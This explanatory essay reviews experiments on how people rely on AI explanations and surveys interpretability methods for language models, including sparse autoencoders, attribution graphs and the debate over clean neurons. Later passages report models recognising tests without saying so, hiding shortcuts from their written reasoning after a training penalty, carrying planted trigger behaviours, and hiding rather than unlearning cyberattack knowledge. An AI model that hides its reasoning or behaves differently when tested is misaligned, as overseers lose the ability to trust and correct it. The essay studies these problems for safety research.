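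On the book reviews that the model got wrong, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5%. Most of the model's mistakes were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen a few learned to rely on the model less.

### Clinicians and biased advice

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used people without relevant expertise, so professionals might do better. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on an experiment with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

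Some advice came from a reasonably good model, and some from a model with a deliberate bias, such as giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
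|---|---|---|
| Good model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, a difference too small to be statistically significant. This is a poor result for explanations, because helping people catch such faults is one of their main purposes. The clinicians were reading short descriptions, not treating patients. A radiologist with more time might have found the heatmaps more useful, but many users of such a system would be generalists with little time.

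### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that people in the earlier experiments might have been making a sensible choice. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people are tempted to accept the advice without checking.

To test this idea, they used mazes, where they could control both kinds of effort. Participants had to find which of four exits was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

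In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Solving a maze that size is slow, but following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted its mistakes about as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried it. People also accepted fewer mistakes when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

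The maze explanation is close to a proof, because an unbroken route shows that the exit is right. Most explanations of predictive models don't let people check the answer this way. SHAP scores might describe exactly how a lender's model reached a risk of 0.80, but a loan officer can't use them to check whether the applicant will default.

A reader can sometimes check a verbal argument, though. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right for six questions and wrong for four. Each group of 20 saw something different:

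| What the students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's own explanations reduced both underreliance and uncorrected errors, and only the students who saw them beat the model's accuracy of 60%. This is one of the best results for explanations in any of these experiments, but these students still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

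In a similar experiment in which 100 students solved the visual puzzles, explanations again gave no significant benefit beyond the AI's answer alone. The researchers suggest that readers can compare a verbal argument directly with the text of an LSAT question, but must translate it into shapes for a puzzle. This fits the maze results, where a drawn route helped but a written one didn't. However, the two experiments also used different AI models, and with only 20 students in each group, the size of the LSAT effect is uncertain.

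Readers have much less to check when a prediction is about a person. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short list of facts whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Some also read its explanation, which the researchers had told it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

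More persuasive explanations hardly changed people's accuracy, though the researchers had predicted they would reduce it. People followed the model more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. People also took longer to decide after reading them. A later analysis suggested that the explanations had increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

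Sources can give readers something to check when an explanation doesn't. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the language model's explanations gave reasons to believe its answer but did not describe how the model had reached it. Some answers came with links to sources, with or without an explanation. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

| What accompanied the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
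|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Each participant saw as many wrong answers as right ones, so sources alone raised overall accuracy by about eight percentage points and explanations alone raised it by three. Adding an explanation to the sources made people worse at catching mistakes, possibly because a convincing paragraph gave them less reason to check. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had picked ones that most people got wrong without help.

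### Thinking before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think harder about an AI's explanations without changing the explanations. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. Some participants saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

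When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately agreed with it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. For people who had to click, wait or answer first, those figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the extra step recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

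The benefit was smaller for the whole decision, which included choosing the replacement. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the change was not significant. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the extra step did not significantly change accuracy. Everyone who saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment supports making people pause but provides little evidence on whether the explanations were useful.

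People who trusted and liked their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design its customers liked best could easily pick the one that led to more mistakes. The gains were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy difficult thinking got the whole decision right 11% of the time with the extra step and 2% without it. Other people showed no significant improvement on this measure.

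Prompting people to reflect doesn't always improve their decisions. In the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, neither asking people reflective questions nor asking how confident they were significantly improved their accuracy, but showing them the AI's confidence did. Each method had only 18 participants, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the prompts.

An extra step also takes time on every case, including the many where the advice is right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested intervening only when a person's trust was unusually high or low. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and other participants answered school science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants in both groups gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI.

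Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust affects reliance, even though a trust rating doesn't show whether that reliance is deserved.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced the two kinds of inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. The results are promising, but the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 other people in each. The method also depends on asking people about their trust after every case, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour.

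### Having a reason to disagree

Someone who stops to think still needs a reason to overrule the model. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a study in which people thought aloud as they used AI predictions and explanations. They drew on three kinds of intuition, which concerned the outcome, the features and the AI's limitations. A loan officer, for example, might feel sure that an applicant will repay, think that the model gives too much weight to debt, and know that it has no record of an inheritance that will soon pay the debt off.

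The study compared explanations based on features with explanations based on examples. The feature-based ones did not improve people's decisions and increased overreliance. People did better with examples, and together with the AI they outperformed either alone. One possible reason is that features such as low income and high debt sound like good reasons to refuse a loan even when the refusal is a mistake, so a loan officer has no cause to question it. Seeing that several very similar applicants repaid their loans would give the officer a reason to doubt the refusal. But Raees and Papangelis list example-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance in other experiments, so this advantage may depend on the task.

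Intuition is most useful when the explanation contains something obviously wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model answered one question by saying that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations. The students who caught the husky classifier using snow had a similarly obvious clue. The biased heatmaps in the hospital experiment were harder to interpret, because a clinician had to know which parts of the X-ray should matter.

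Intuition can also lead people to reject good advice. Whether people should overrule a model depends partly on how good they are at the task compared with the model. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Providing explanations made no significant difference.

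This suggests letting people make the decisions where they know something the model doesn't. The loan officer who knows about the inheritance can improve on the model's decision. The most useful explanation for the officer may be a list of the facts the model used, which would show that the inheritance is missing.

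## What can be seen inside large language models?

A lender's model makes one prediction from a short list of facts, so a score for each fact can be a useful explanation. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token separately from all the text before it. For a 200-token question and a 500-token answer, a full set of attributions would contain about 225,000 scores. More than half of them would link one part of the answer to an earlier part of the answer, rather than to the question.

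Even for a single token, the scores from gradient methods show only which parts of the input the model used, not how it used them. If a model correctly completes "36+59=", both numbers will score highly whatever method of addition it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the calculation itself, which requires finding parts of the network that a person can name.

### Neurons with several jobs

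A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Layers of neurons sit between the attention layers. Each neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the token's current list. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the token's list.

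A straightforward way to label a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages that activate it most, but these passages often have nothing obvious in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the best-known example, from InceptionV1, the image network that Summit displays, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

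The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. (A feature here is something the network has learned to detect, not a column of input data.) Suppose a model has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and needs to represent Arabic text, DNA sequences and computer code. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

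Arabic = (1, 0), DNA = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the results. If only Arabic is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only Arabic. If Arabic and DNA appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Neither neuron has a single meaning, so anyone who tried to label the neurons one at a time would be confused.

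A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average penalty of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that responds to two features.

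### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, software can search for them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. For a list of activations x, it calculates

fᵢ = max(0, [W(x − b) + c]ᵢ), and x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, dᵢ is its direction, and W, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

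‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalises every active feature, so that the autoencoder represents each token with few of them. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce this second penalty by making the fᵢ tiny and the directions long. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

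Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the feature was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. No single neuron responded in this way. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, which is better evidence than the feature's match with Arabic text because it shows that the model used the feature.

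One of the researchers also scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score for features was 12 out of 14. The median for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not even guess the neuron's role.

The team published a searchable display of every feature, showing passages where it is active, the tokens it makes more likely, and the effect of removing it. A second display lists the features active on each token of a text. Readers could therefore check the paper's examples against a random sample, which is an advantage over having only a few chosen pictures.

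It is less clear how much of the model the features capture. Replacing the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that such percentages make the method look better than it is. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Both figures can be true because the last small improvements in prediction take the most computing power to achieve.

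A feature that looks meaningful may also reflect the text more than the network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested so many regions of the salmon's brain that some predicted social emotions by chance. Méloux and colleagues report that attributions, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

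Bricken and colleagues had run this check by shuffling their model's weights. The autoencoder still found features for single words, such as "file", but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the other features. So learning did add something, but a feature that responds to one word is weak evidence of learning.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how they produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method of drawing the steps as a graph. Researchers first train a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input rather than rebuilding the layer's activations. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer. Replacing all the neurons with transcoder features gives a replacement model.

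The replacement is a rough copy. On a small 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. To explain one prompt, the software therefore corrects the copy:

1. It runs the original model and records its attention patterns and the replacement's error at every point.
2. It adds the errors back and holds the attention patterns fixed, so the corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
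3. It draws a node for every active feature, input token, error and likely output, and an arrow from node s to node t with the strength aₛ × wₛₜ. Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how much s affects t per unit of activation. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
4. It removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

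The result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people read it in an interactive display. They click on a node to see texts where that feature is active, follow arrows backwards from the answer, and group similar nodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers combined them because only the word's first letter mattered here. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough, so the tidy diagrams in the paper are partly their interpretation.

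The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, shows the paths that lead to the answer, which scores on the two numbers could not show. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. An explanation based on carrying the one would be correct arithmetic but would not describe these paths.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model gave 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the correct approximate size of the sum. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92. It gave 91, and the researchers warned against overinterpreting such figures.

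These tests matter because the corrected copy is built to match the original's output, and would do so even if the two used different mechanisms. The graph also leaves out the reasons for the attention patterns, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, although researchers can at least test the graph's individual arrows on the original model.

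### Turning activations into words

Two of Anthropic's 2026 methods translate activations directly, without building a graph. One of them, the Jacobian lens, averages gradients over many positions in many texts to get a fixed conversion from a layer's activations to words. It can reveal an intermediate step that the model never writes down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups whose gradients were too noisy. The website Neuronpedia has a public interactive demonstration of the improved version on an open model.

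The other method produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts with two copies of the language model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

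Lipton had warned about a second model that learned to imitate human explanations of a game. These descriptions are more closely tied to the model because they have to carry information about the activation. But the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and a description could contain enough to rebuild the activation while still including wrong details. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning one in its written output. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, which seems essential for explanations that read this smoothly.

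### "Already clean"

All these tools add machinery that may itself be wrong. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that much of this machinery is unnecessary. Cammarata had worked on the early studies that convinced the field that neurons were tangled, and now thinks those studies were misread.

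According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The essay also re-examines the circuit first used to introduce the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature in those dog neurons, some later neuron should read that combination back out, but Cammarata found none that did.

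Cammarata then trained versions of InceptionV1 with an improved design but the same size and training data. With the new design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. They did not combine unrelated things in the same neuron, which the superposition hypothesis would suggest they should.

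Cammarata's main idea about language models is "recursive generalization", meaning that the range of things a neuron detects expands in related steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure.

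### What counts as one job?

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and tools and count different units, so the rise does not track one quantity over time. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative counts as two clean poles, but could count as one neuron with two functions.

The result also depends on the weakest activation the researcher counts. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. If the researcher counts only passages that produce at least half the neuron's maximum activation, they are all about the Titanic, so the neuron has one function. If the threshold is a tenth of the maximum, the neuron might have one broad function or three related ones, depending on the researcher's taste. Cammarata acknowledges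 this, and adds that in small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

Bricken and colleagues sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron's strong activations can seem to share one meaning when its weak ones do not. Their sampling probably explains part of the gap between their median score of 0 and Cammarata's 90%. Researchers can test how much the model uses weak activations, which determines whether it is reasonable to ignore them.

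### The objections

Some readers were enthusiastic about the essay, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year, but several prominent researchers disagreed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) names Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among those who dispute the claim.

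Ten months before the essay, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to work that directly solves problems in making advanced AI safe. This change suggests judging a method by whether it helps with a practical task, which a percentage of clean neurons cannot show by itself.

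Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because naming a neuron is different from understanding what thousands of neurons do together. In Lipton's terms, a network of readable neurons would be decomposable but not simulatable, like Breiman's random forest, whose individual tests are easy to read but whose combined vote is impossible to follow. There is no agreed way to measure either percentage, and Hilton's seems even harder to measure.

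### The November tests

Arora, Wu and colleagues had also returned to neurons, as Cammarata did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits without a replacement model.

In November, Goodfire published its technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which supports the decision to focus on strong activations.

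But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that the test had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. The same post applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, that would be too many labels for a person to read to understand one token.

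Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably aren't in superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream, the channel that connects them, where there is much more need to save space. The superposition hypothesis could therefore be right about the residual stream even if it is wrong about the neurons Cammarata studied.

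Two posts from Anthropic's fellows programme, which funds outside researchers, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In one of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron in a Llama model responded to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects the two. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view, but it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions.

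In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a practical use of neurons, detecting harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They therefore seem most useful for detecting a kind of harm that nobody has labelled yet. Neurons also steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

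Finetuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model, can introduce a hidden behaviour, such as one that appears only after a particular phrase. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers alone could easily miss.

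These results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that outsiders do not know whether its techniques apply to the private designs of the leading laboratories. According to the post, the original aim was to explain and predict problematic behaviour in new situations. A label based on the texts that researchers happened to collect may not cover those situations.

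### Can a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is far easier to read than neurons. It is also a better candidate for an explanation than an account written afterwards, because the model predicts each token of the answer from the text so far, including the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the result. MYCIN's traces were faithful because the rules on the screen were the whole calculation, whereas written reasoning leaves out the long calculation the network performs to produce each token.

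A model's written reasoning can easily become misleading. In October 2026 Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty seems to have taught the model to leave some shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google gave the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

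The written part of a model's reasoning may also shrink as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in a December post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. It now prioritizes monitoring activations for problems that don't appear in the text and finding the causes of particular incidents.

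A reader can still partly test written reasoning by changing a step and letting the model continue, which shows whether the answer depends on that step. If the model still refuses a loan after someone deletes the paragraph about debt, that paragraph was probably not the reason. This test can't reveal a reason the model never wrote down, so readers also need the internal methods.

### When agents do the reading

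People can't label millions of neurons, so language models increasingly do it. In the 2023 version of this method, a model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model given only that description then predicts the feature's activations on new text. Bricken and colleagues also had Claude use the descriptions to choose which tokens a feature would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

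By 2026 agents were running the experiments too. In the Goodfire study, agents investigated and described each neuron, and a judge model tested the descriptions. The judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but it was distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text, which is fairly easy. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of the others, the description would seem to fit about 50 passages where the neuron doesn't fire for each one where it does.

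Tigges and colleagues included harder tests, which are more convincing because a vague description should fail them. They switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. An agent could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

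The *Neuron Persona Library*, a less careful project, raised and lowered the contribution of each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons and asked the model who it was. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the replies, and according to the site, no human has checked the labels. Checking them at one minute each would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

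A person can check a random sample of the labels instead. If 300 sampled labels are all correct, the error rate is probably below 1%, but there could still be more than 8,000 wrong labels in the full library. Sampling is enough to judge whether the library is generally reliable, but it's a poor way to find the one neuron involved in a hidden behaviour, whose label may be the only one that matters in an audit.

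People therefore check an agent's account of the model instead of reading the model themselves. The person who traced the graph for "Digital" could see the features before deciding to combine them, but someone who reads an agent's summary sees only the groups the agent chose, much as Keim's analyst saw only the places the clustering algorithm had picked out. The summary will also be fluent, which tends to make people accept mistakes. If similar models write the descriptions, judge them and summarise the results, they may all miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

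An auditor can ask an agent for predictions, which are easier to check than a summary. If the agent reports that a neuron makes a finetuned model approve bad loans, it should also predict what will happen to ten new applications when someone switches the neuron off. The auditor can choose the applications, run the model and compare the results without reading any of the agent's reasoning. The auditor must still decide which behaviours are worth testing and what the agent might have had no reason to look for.
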